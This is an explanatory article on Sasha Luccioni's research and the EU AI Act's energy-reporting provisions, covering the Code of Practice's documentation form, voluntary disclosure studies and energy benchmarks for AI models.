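# Sasha Luccioni on environmental reporting provisions in the EU AI Act

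## What the AI Act says about energy use

Sasha Luccioni is a researcher who measures how much energy AI systems use. She led climate work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, and co-founded the Sustainable AI Group in 2026. She argues that AI companies should have to publish energy figures in a standard form. Much of that argument concerns the European Union's AI Act, which she and her co-authors analyzed in a policy primer (September 2024) and a legal and technical paper (March 2026).

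The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of it deals with health, safety and fundamental rights. Only a few articles and annexes mention energy. Some of these place duties on companies, others place duties only on the European Commission (the EU's executive), and one invites companies to take voluntary action.

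### Training, inference and the models the Act covers

A model uses energy during training and inference. In training, before release, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model on specialized chips and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers a request. One answer uses very little energy compared with a training run, but the total grows for as long as people use the model. Researchers report both in watt-hours (Wh), kilowatt-hours (1 kWh is 1,000 Wh) or megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000,000 Wh).

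The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The law firm White & Case gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. The Act treats some systems as high-risk, including safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as biometric identification.

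Most duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. A company that only uses someone else's model is a deployer and has no duty to document that model's energy use.

### The energy figure for general-purpose models

Only one provision of the AI Act requires companies to give an energy figure. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and show it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". They also include the training time and the computing resources used for training, such as the number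 of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources.

Suppose a provider estimates the energy used by a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If each chip completed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run took about 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, the run used about 6,900 MWh. Assuming half the speed would double the estimate, and the annex does not specify which speed to assume.

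The annex also doesn't specify a unit or whether the figure should cover training, inference or both. The item appears in a list about the model's elements and development process, which suggests training, but the phrase "of the model" is broader. For every item on the list, providers need to supply information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

Article 53(5) gives the Commission the power to set methods for measuring and calculating computing resources and energy use, so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". It would do so by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The Commission does not have to use this power, and the article sets no deadline for doing so.

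### Who sees the figure

Providers have to disclose the energy figure only to the authorities, and only on request. They must also prepare documents for companies that want to build on the model, but the list of contents in the European Commission's text of *Annex XII* does not include energy use. Neither a firm choosing between two models nor the public therefore has a right under the Act to learn which one uses less energy. Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the content they used for training.

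Confidentiality rules limit what the authorities can do with the energy figures they obtain. Article 53(7) applies the protections of Article 78 to everything obtained under Article 53. *Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. A provider can still publish its own figure, and Article 78 does not make all energy data a trade secret. But if a provider claims confidentiality, the AI Office has a strong reason not to disclose the figure.

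### How far the open-source exemption goes

Providers of many open-source models do not have to record an energy figure. Article 53(2) exempts a provider from documenting a model for authorities and for companies building on it if the provider meets two conditions. The provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. Releasing the weights under a restrictive license is not enough. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

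A provider does not have to publish its model's energy use to qualify for the exemption. An exempt provider can therefore be quite open about its model without documenting or disclosing how much energy it consumes.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models whose capabilities could do large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the size of the run in the example above. The most compute-heavy open models are therefore still subject to the energy duty. Smaller ones are exempt even if very many people use them, because the threshold is based on training compute and excludes inference. White & Case point out that energy consumption is itself a factor in classifying a model as a systemic risk. Its role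 is modest, since the Act's criteria mention estimated training energy as one possible proxy for the amount of computation.

### High-risk systems

Article 11 also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires them to list the computing resources they used "to develop, train, test and validate" the system and to describe the hardware on which it should run. It does not require energy figures, and unlike Annex XI, it does not require anyone to calculate energy use from computing resources. The documentation also does not record how much energy the system uses once customers are using it. National authorities and notified bodies, the organizations that certify products before sale, read this documentation.

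### Standards, codes of conduct and reviews

The remaining provisions concern future rules and voluntary effort. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies to work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. It must also ask them to work on reporting and documentation that would improve AI systems' resource performance, such as by reducing a high-risk system's energy consumption over its lifecycle. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, lead the drafting, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

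A company that follows a harmonized standard (one the EU has officially published) is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. This is a weak incentive to follow a standard on energy efficiency, since no article requires providers to build efficient models. The incentive would be stronger for a standard on documentation. Providers who follow neither a standard nor the 2025 Code of Practice, which is voluntary and covers general-purpose models, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

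*Article 95*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deals with voluntary codes of conduct, which are separate from the Code of Practice. The AI Office and the member states must help companies and other groups draw them up. The codes may cover assessing and minimizing the environmental impact of AI systems, and they need clear objectives and performance indicators. In 2025 White & Case reported that no such codes existed yet.

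Article 112 is the Act's only provision that could lead to stronger energy rules. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report publicly on progress with the standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models. The European Commission's text of *Article 112* also requires the report to assess whether further measures are necessary, "including binding measures or actions". A separate evaluation of the voluntary codes, also due by August 2028, must consider environmental sustainability. Both reviews cover policy instruments, so neither will necessarily show how much energy a particular model uses.

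| Provision | Force | Who must do what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | Binding; exempts open-source models without systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models record known or estimated energy consumption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Article 11, Annex IV | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems record computing resources, with no energy figure | National authorities and notified bodies |
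| Article 40(2) | Binding on the Commission, voluntary for companies | The Commission requests energy standards | Users of the standards, once these exist |
| Article 95(2)(b) | Voluntary for companies | The AI Office and member states facilitate environmental codes of conduct | No publication duty |
| Article 112(6) | Binding on the Commission | The Commission reports on energy standards by August 2028 | The public |
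| Article 78 | Binding on authorities | Authorities protect confidential information | Not applicable |

### What Parliament proposed in 2023

The European Parliament had asked for considerably more in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023. Providers of foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) would have had to use applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, once those standards existed. They would also have had to design their models so that people could measure and log energy consumption over the whole lifecycle. High-risk systems would have needed a similar logging function, and their providers would have had to consider environmental risks in their risk management.

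These duties were dropped in negotiations with the Council. The duty to cut consumption was replaced by a request for standards, and lifecycle measurement by a single entry in a technical file, which the provider may estimate. The loss of logging probably matters most for inference, because a provider can reconstruct a training run from computing records, whereas energy use during inference depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and what hardware it runs on.

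### The position in late 2026

The duty to document energy use has applied since 2 August 2025, the date that ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives for the chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so many older models may still lawfully lack an energy entry.

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, it may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. It can impose the same fine for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Providers get at least 21 days to respond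 to preliminary findings, and the Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model it is evaluating. In principle, such access could help an evaluator check an energy figure.

It is unclear whether the AI Office will spend effort on energy. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool, to be followed by formal powers if dialogue fails. Its description of these dialogues covers the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks from the most advanced models, but not energy documentation.

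*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the substance of the energy provisions, and it left Articles 53, 78 and 112 and Annexes IV, XI and XII as they were. Small mid-cap companies, a size class just above small and medium-sized firms, may now use a simplified form for high-risk documentation, and the authorities must consider their needs when encouraging codes of conduct. Article 40 now includes a further request for standards to help companies comply with the Act and EU product law together. The change with the most practical effect on energy is a delay to the documentation duty for high-risk systems, which includes the entry on computing resources. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated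 products.

The energy standards are late as well. The advocacy group SDIA has noted that the Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, well before the Act was final. In July 2026, *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still listed the energy standards as undelivered and the detailed documentation requirements as undefined. Digital Watch reported in *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* that the Commission had consulted on how to measure AI's energy use. Without a common method, two providers can both comply with Annex XI but file figures that the AI Office cannot reliably compare.

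## What Luccioni says the Act requires and what it leaves voluntary

Luccioni's account of what the AI Act requires narrowed between 2024 and 2026. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, she and two Hugging Face colleagues described several of its energy clauses as reporting duties. By March 2026, she and three other co-authors were arguing that the Act never mentions inference and that the public can't see what providers document. The legal text mostly supports the later account, although lawyers disagree about inference.

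### The 2024 primer

Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell wrote *The Environmental Impacts of AI* (2024) for policymakers and the general public, and they cover the AI Act in two paragraphs. They correctly note that the Act names environmental protection as one of its core values, as Article 1 includes it among the Act's aims. They also write that companies must take energy consumption into account when training and deploying models, but no article imposes that duty.

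According to the primer, providers of general-purpose models should "share" the models' known or estimated energy consumption. Readers could take "share" to mean "publish", which Article 53 does not require.

The primer's account of high-risk systems departs further from the Act. It says these systems should report their consumption of energy and "other resources" over their life cycle, which could include water and minerals if the standards are detailed enough. This language comes from Article 40, which requires the Commission to request standards but does not require providers to report anything. Luccioni and her co-authors recognized that the detail would depend on future standards, but treated the reporting duty as if it already existed.

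They were more cautious about the codes of conduct. Because adoption is voluntary, they thought it unclear whether the codes would achieve anything. Their doubt was reasonable, since there were still no such codes a year later.

### The 2026 paper

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) compares the rules in eleven jurisdictions. Luccioni wrote it with Kai Ebert and Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina in Germany, and Boris Gamazaychikov, then at Salesforce. They asked whether each jurisdiction's rules are mandatory, whether they apply to whole data centers or to individual AI models, and how environmentally ambitious they are.

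The EU came out as the most advanced, because it at least tries to make companies account for individual models. Its separate data center rules require sites of 500 kilowatts or more to report to an EU database, which publishes only aggregate numbers. You also can't tell from facility figures what the computers were doing. A data center running efficient search software may report the same total as one running reasoning models, even though a single query uses far more energy in the second.

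Even so, the authors call the AI Act's rules "partial, inconsistent and mostly limited to transparency provisions". The rules are inconsistent because the energy entry applies to general-purpose models but not to high-risk systems. If a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model, the firm that made the model must give the authorities an energy figure, but the company selling the hiring tool does not have to. This reading is more accurate than the primer's, and it no longer includes a life-cycle reporting duty for high-risk systems.

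Ebert and Hacker had earlier argued that the Act requires more than transparency. In *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024) noted that providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must assess risks to fundamental rights. Since Article 1 mentions environmental protection alongside those rights, they concluded that the assessments should also cover environmental harm. They acknowledged that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights complicates this argument because it treats environmental protection as an objective, not an individual right. Even if regulators accepted the argument, the Act would not require detailed reporting of the results.

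The 2026 paper makes three main complaints about what the Act leaves out. The Act doesn't mention inference. The Code of Practice does, but companies can choose not to follow it. Only authorities, who must respect confidentiality, can see the documentation, so "researchers, NGOs and the general public are left in the dark".

The paper's complaint about secrecy is the easiest to confirm, and it arguably understates the problem. Authorities see the documentation only on request, and the Code requires the AI Office to name specific items and state its legal basis and purpose. A national authority has to go through the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. So for more than a year, a provider could keep an energy figure on file without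 the AI Office formally asking to see it.

Luccioni sounded more positive in May 2026, in an interview for WIRED's *What It Will Take to Make AI Sustainable*. She said that sustainability had been "a pretty big part" of the Act from the beginning and that "the first reporting initiatives are coming out". She didn't say which initiatives, but she may have meant a Commission consultation that ran until 15 May. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes it as an exercise to inform the Act's energy objectives and a possible energy label. The consultation was preparation for reporting and did not oblige any company to publish a figure. "A pretty big part" is also a generous description, even if interview remarks needn't be as precise as a legal paper, because only one provision of the Act requires companies to give an energy figure.

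### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency, designed the form so that providers could record in one place everything Annexes XI and XII require. Companies that sign the chapter commit to documenting at least what the form lists, keeping the documentation up to date, and retaining old versions for ten years after the model's release. Ebert and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most major AI companies had signed the Code.

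On the form, the provider reports the energy used for training, measured or estimated, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. Until the Commission sets an official method, the provider must also describe the method it used. A provider that can't estimate the figure because it lacks critical information from a compute or hardware supplier may enter "N/A", but it must say what type of information is missing.

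The form has no field for inference energy, although the heading reads "Energy consumption (during training and inference)". In the inference entry, providers give a "benchmarked amount of computation" in floating-point operations and describe the hardware and the test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). According to a footnote, inference energy is part of the "energy consumption of the model" under Annex XI, but it depends on more than the model, so providers report only what depends on the model alone.

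Secondary accounts sometimes confuse inference compute with inference energy. Ebert and colleagues (2026) correctly say that the Code adds a requirement to document inference compute, but a few lines later they refer to a "requirement for inference energy".

The same amount of computation can use very different amounts of energy. Suppose the test task takes 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, the sample value printed on the form. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, the task uses about 350 Wh. Chips often run well below that speed when generating text because they spend time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the speed and the same power, the task would use about 3,500 Wh, but the provider would enter the same figure on the form. The AI Office would know which hardware the provider used, but not how long the task took or how much power the chips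 drew.

The footnote is right about a model's total inference energy. But the form already calls for a fixed task and named hardware, and a provider could measure the energy used in that test. The AI Energy Score, a benchmark Luccioni co-leads, works this way.

### Whether the Act covers inference

The Code is voluntary, so its inference entry binds only the companies that choose to follow it. Ebert and colleagues (2026) point out that a signatory can leave at any time and demonstrate compliance by other means, and might do so if it thinks the Code goes beyond the law. Whether such a company would still have to document inference depends on what the Act itself requires.

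Two years earlier, Ebert, Alder and colleagues had concluded that the energy entry in Annex XI covers only the development of a model. They proposed getting around this gap through the requirement that providers give authorities and downstream companies (those that build on the model) technical information on how to integrate it into a product. They argued that this information could reasonably include the computing resources needed for inference, which would help downstream companies plan their own use of resources. They acknowledged that the provisions on integration do not explicitly mention energy, and that a figure for a typical request would not give the total unless someone also reported the number of requests. Alder, Ebert, Herbrich and Hacker repeated the argument in *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, calling it a "novel interpretation".

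The Code's drafters instead treated inference as part of the "energy consumption of the model". The inference entry on the form therefore goes only to the AI Office and national authorities, not to downstream companies, which the 2024 proposal would have helped.

According to the 2026 paper, a provider could challenge the drafters' reading by arguing that the energy entry belongs to a paragraph of Annex XI about the "process for development", and that running a finished model for customers is not part of developing it. On this view, the Code goes beyond the Act, and a provider can ignore the inference entry without breaking the law.

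This argument is serious, but the annex only partly supports it. The paragraph covers the model's elements as well as its development, and one entry concerns the technical means of integrating the model into products, which happens after release. The entry on computing resources refers specifically to training, while the energy entry refers to the model. Legislators could have used the same wording in both entries if they had wanted to cover only training energy. However, a provider documenting its model before release cannot know how many people will use it. The text seems to allow a reading that includes energy used for inference, but it does not clearly require that reading.

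*The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls the Act's omission of inference a "problematic loophole". MLex, however, states without qualification that the law requires providers to disclose energy consumption for "their training and operations".

The Commission has not clearly said whether providers must document the energy used for inference. In 2026 the AI Office published answers to frequently asked questions about general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* lists the documentation of energy consumption among the topics, but reports no position on inference. According to Digital Watch, the Commission's consultation on measurement covered training, operational use and inference. This suggests that the Commission wants to be able to measure inference energy, but it doesn't establish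 that providers must already document it. The Commission could settle the question without a new law, because Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annex XI by delegated act in light of technological developments.

### The complaint about missing energy data

The "N/A" option for training energy has caused a separate dispute. Soon after the Code appeared, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, argued that the exemption violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed the Code (Bertuzzi, July 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The exemption stayed. In October he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, that the exemption contradicts the binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi,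 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

Lagodinsky has a good argument from the text, because Annex XI lets providers estimate an unknown figure and makes no exception for missing supplier data. Providers must also report most of what an estimate needs elsewhere on the form, including how many days of chip time the training took. The form's sample answer is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on the newer H100s. At typical maximum power ratings of 400 and 700 watts, that comes to about 7,200 MWh, excluding cooling and other equipment. Ebert, Alder and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as a workable way to estimate energy use.

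The exemption addresses a real difficulty. Smaller developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, and Ebert, Alder and colleagues note that they depend on those companies for energy data, while the Act places no direct duties on cloud services. A developer may therefore not know how much power its chips drew or how much went to cooling. But missing data usually makes an estimate less precise and seldom makes one impossible, so on a strict reading of the form, "N/A" should be rare. The Code also says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that uses the exemption too freely could still be breaking the law. How much the exemption lets companies leave out depends largely on how readily the AI Office accepts missing data as a reason for "N/A".

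Before he went to the Ombudsman, Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. He had also suggested that it approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would make it apply uniformly across the EU. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says she asked the Commission to address the specific concerns about energy reporting and to clarify why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked what reasoning it would use to decide whether to adopt an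 implementing act.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to act, so the decision does not remove the "N/A" option from the form.

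## Her evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short

The AI Act lets providers show their energy figures to the authorities alone, so the public learns only what companies choose to publish. To find out how much that was, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and two colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, sorted 754 AI models by how much their developers had disclosed and checked which heavily used models came with any data. They also read 100 news articles to see what numbers the press was using.

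### How many models come with a figure

The 754 models were released between 2010 and early 2025 and come from the research group Epoch AI's dataset of models that were state of the art, highly cited or historically notable. A model counted as "direct disclosure" if its developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions, and as "indirect disclosure" if the developer published enough for outsiders to estimate them, such as the training compute or the model's weights. The rest counted as "no disclosure".

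Before 2019, no developer on the list reported energy or emissions directly, and 17% of models had indirect disclosure. Disclosure then increased until 2022, when 10% of that year's models had direct figures. It fell as commercial models became more common, and by early 2025 most new models on the list had no disclosure at all.

The count shows a decline, but from a very low peak. The dataset averages about 50 models a year, so 10% may be only a handful of models, and a few research groups could have changed the figure. The categories are also coarse, since a rough estimate from a chip's rated power counts the same as a metered reading. Of the eleven training runs in the paper's appendix, three have an emissions figure but no energy figure.

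Every model in that count has equal weight, however many people use it. To see what people were using, the authors used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. Among its 20 most-used models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, and three models from DeepSeek and Mistral had indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens.

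Luccioni and colleagues conclude that most users of language models have no information about their environmental impact. The OpenRouter data don't quite establish this, because they measure tokens rather than users, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users. A count that included the ChatGPT and Gemini apps would probably have shown even less disclosure that month. A few months later it might have shown more, since Google published a figure for Gemini in August 2025 and the study's categories don't depend on how useful a figure is.

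### Where the 3 Wh figure came from

The media study covered 100 articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption", published up to 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 said a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Another 22 gave a different precise number, and only five called for caution or said the true figure was unknown.

Luccioni and her co-authors traced the 3 Wh figure to John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. That October, the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied Hennessy's ratio by the 0.3 Wh that Google had given for an average search in 2009, and published an estimate of about 3 Wh per exchange. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old. He also seems to have been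 talking about money rather than energy, since Reuters called AI a "billion-dollar search problem" in its headline.

By 2025 the 3 Wh figure was probably about ten times too high for a typical request. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported a median of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt in Google's Gemini app. They also cited 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, from a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But Google says its energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. So 3 Wh may not have been far off when de Vries published it, even though the reasoning behind it was weak.

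Misleading figures can also make AI's emissions look lower than they are. Nine of the articles repeated a claim that training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. The claim comes from a 2019 paper led by Emma Strubell, a co-author of *Misinformation by Omission*. The figure, 284 tonnes, was for an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a better model design. Most training runs emit far less than that, but Meta has reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

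The news sample shows how widely a weak number spread among articles on this subject. It doesn't show whether readers believed the number, or whether journalists would have dropped it if OpenAI had published a better one. Repeating the search after Altman's post could have tested the second question.

### How the AI Energy Score measures models

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov also lead a project that measures energy use directly. The AI Energy Score covers ten tasks, such as generating text, summarizing documents and classifying images. For each task, the team assembled 1,000 inputs from three existing datasets. They run every model on Nvidia H100 graphics chips, and software records how much energy the chips use. The score is reported in watt-hours per 1,000 queries and leaves out the energy used by processors, memory and cooling.

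The project also gives each model one to five stars relative to the others tested for the same task. For text generation, it first splits the models into three classes by size. It then divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, so one very inefficient model can improve the rating of all the others. Of the twelve small text models tested in December 2025, one used 82 Wh per 1,000 queries and got one star. The other eleven got four or five stars, although their energy use varied by a factor of eight.

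The benchmark is good for comparing models under identical conditions, but it doesn't measure how much energy a query uses in a commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues object that it runs one query at a time, whereas a large service processes many together and so uses its chips more fully. They note that two methods of measuring the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave results that differed sixfold, from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt. A University of Michigan benchmark comes closer to commercial conditions by varying how many queries run together.

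### The cost of reasoning

The December 2025 results included reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that the team tested 40 open models and found that reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without the feature or with it switched off. An earlier version of the same news story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the average as 100 times. In their March 2026 paper, Ebert and colleagues, including Luccioni, also reported an average of 30 times, and said that some models used 150 to 700 times as much energy as their own base model.

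The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists five small models under both ordinary text generation and reasoning:

| Model | Text generation (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Reasoning (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791 | 697 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,462 | 514 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,479 | 352 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.39 | 11,811 | 343 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 547 | 46 |

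The paper's conclusion omits the average and gives only the 150- to 700-fold increase in energy use from reasoning. A policymaker who reads only the conclusion would take the most extreme results as typical.

Even the correct ratios depend on how long the ordinary answers were. The paper attributes the difference partly to length, because reasoning models produce 300 to 800 times as many tokens. If an ordinary answer had 400 tokens, like a typical reply from Mistral's chatbot, the reasoning version would need at least 120,000. So the ordinary answers in the test were presumably very short, and the ratio in everyday chat is probably smaller. Reasoning still uses much more energy, and users can't see how much if a company publishes one figure for all its prompts.

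### The search calculation

The 2026 paper also estimates how generative AI has changed the energy used by web search. Its inputs are 792 billion Google searches in 2009 at 0.3 Wh each, and 5 trillion in 2025 at the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for Gemini:

- 2009: 792 billion × 0.3 Wh ≈ 238 million kWh
- 2025: 5 trillion × 0.24 Wh = 1,200 million kWh

That is a fivefold increase. The paper says sixfold, which is roughly how much the number of searches grew, so the authors may have overlooked the lower energy per query.

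The larger problem is the assumption that every search in 2025 uses Gemini, which the authors acknowledge is false. The 0.24 Wh figure also describes a prompt in the Gemini app, and an AI summary above search results may use more or less. And because the figure is a median, multiplying it by the number of searches doesn't give total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth prompt uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the average is 1.18 Wh. The calculation is best read as an illustration of how growth in use can outweigh efficiency gains. Google could replace it with an actual total but has not published one.

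### The case for voluntary reporting

Google's paper is the best evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. Google could have reported 0.10 Wh per prompt by counting only the active AI chips, as many benchmarks do. It chose to include processors, memory, idle machines kept in reserve and data center overheads such as cooling, which raised the figure to 0.24 Wh. It also explained what it left out, such as training and the user's own device. Mistral went further in one respect by publishing a peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment, conducted with the French environment agency ADEME. The assessment estimated the footprint of a 400-token reply at 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent and 45 milliliters of water.

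Some policy researchers want to build on such efforts. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, recommended that governments develop transparency standards and seek voluntary commitments from developers. Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan, of Vanderbilt University, make a fuller argument in *The energy and environmental footprint of AI* (2025). They expect disclosure to help efficient companies win customers who care about energy, and to save data center operators money as demand moves to models that need less power. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* describes them as cautiously optimistic that some developers have enough to gain from disclosure to go first, and that others might follow. The three researchers think the current US government is unlikely to require disclosure.

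They agree with Luccioni that the existing information is poor. When they put the same query into four online footprint calculators, the highest estimate for one model was 58 times the lowest. They are also open to several remedies, including national, international and private standards. Their argument is therefore more that disclosure can improve without mandates than that mandates are a bad idea.

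### Luccioni's reply

Ebert and colleagues respond that Google's and Mistral's per-prompt figures are "incomparable and difficult to interpret on a macro level" because neither company says how many prompts it handles or what a representative prompt looks like. For example, Mistral's figure of 45 milliliters of water is about 170 times Google's 0.26, but Mistral assessed the model's life cycle while Google counted only water used for cooling in its data centers, so readers can't tell which assistant uses more water for the same task.

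The lack of totals matters just as much. The paper estimates that ChatGPT could use as much energy in a year as over a million US homes, based on 2.5 billion requests a day and an outside estimate of 18 Wh for a medium-length GPT-5 request. With Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, the same calculation gives about 30,000 homes. Altman's figure is inconclusive because it predates GPT-5 and came without a method. The paper's larger number is no more reliable, and OpenAI has the data to determine which is closer.

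This reply is convincing about the figures published so far, but it doesn't prove that voluntary disclosure must fail. Companies could agree on a common method and publish totals without a law. The harder problem is that they choose when to publish and what to include, so those with poor results can stay silent. Google described its figure as "substantially lower than many public estimates", and a company with a higher figure would have less reason to publish it.

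### What changed in 2026

A year after Google's paper, no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). A customer choosing between a company's large and small models had no official energy figure for either.

Smaller providers have done more. In October 2026 the Swedish company Berget AI began showing customers the estimated emissions of each request and released its method for anyone to use. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) reports that, on the same hardware, a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 causes roughly 0.4 grams of CO₂ emissions in Sweden but 3.2 grams in Texas. The company's disclosure fits the Vanderbilt authors' prediction that companies will disclose when it gives them an advantage, because Sweden's clean electricity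 makes a Swedish provider look good. But it is weak evidence of whether companies without that advantage will do the same.

The AI Energy Score leaderboard was last updated in December 2025, although the project planned updates about every six months. In September 2026 Luccioni's new organization, the Sustainable AI Group, launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models such as GPT and Claude. The team ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models under realistic conditions, then matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. They estimate that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold, and that a typical session with an AI agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model used more energy, so price doesn't reliably indicate energy use.

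These are estimates, and Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so it misses much of the extra energy that a wordier model uses in practice. Gamazaychikov, who runs the group, told Heatmap News that he hoped companies that disagreed with the estimates would "prove it with some actual data". Google's disclosure has already improved the estimates for Gemini, which CLEER bases on the figure Google published in 2025 because outsiders can't measure energy use on Google's own chips.

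## The disclosure rules she proposes and the objections to them

Luccioni and six co-authors argued for public energy figures in a 2024 comment in *Nature*, "Light bulbs have energy ratings — so why can't AI chatbots?". The EU has required energy labels on appliances since the 1990s, with color-coded grades that let buyers compare two fridges at a glance. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, summarize the comment as arguing that people need similar information about AI to make informed choices, which may then change how they use it.

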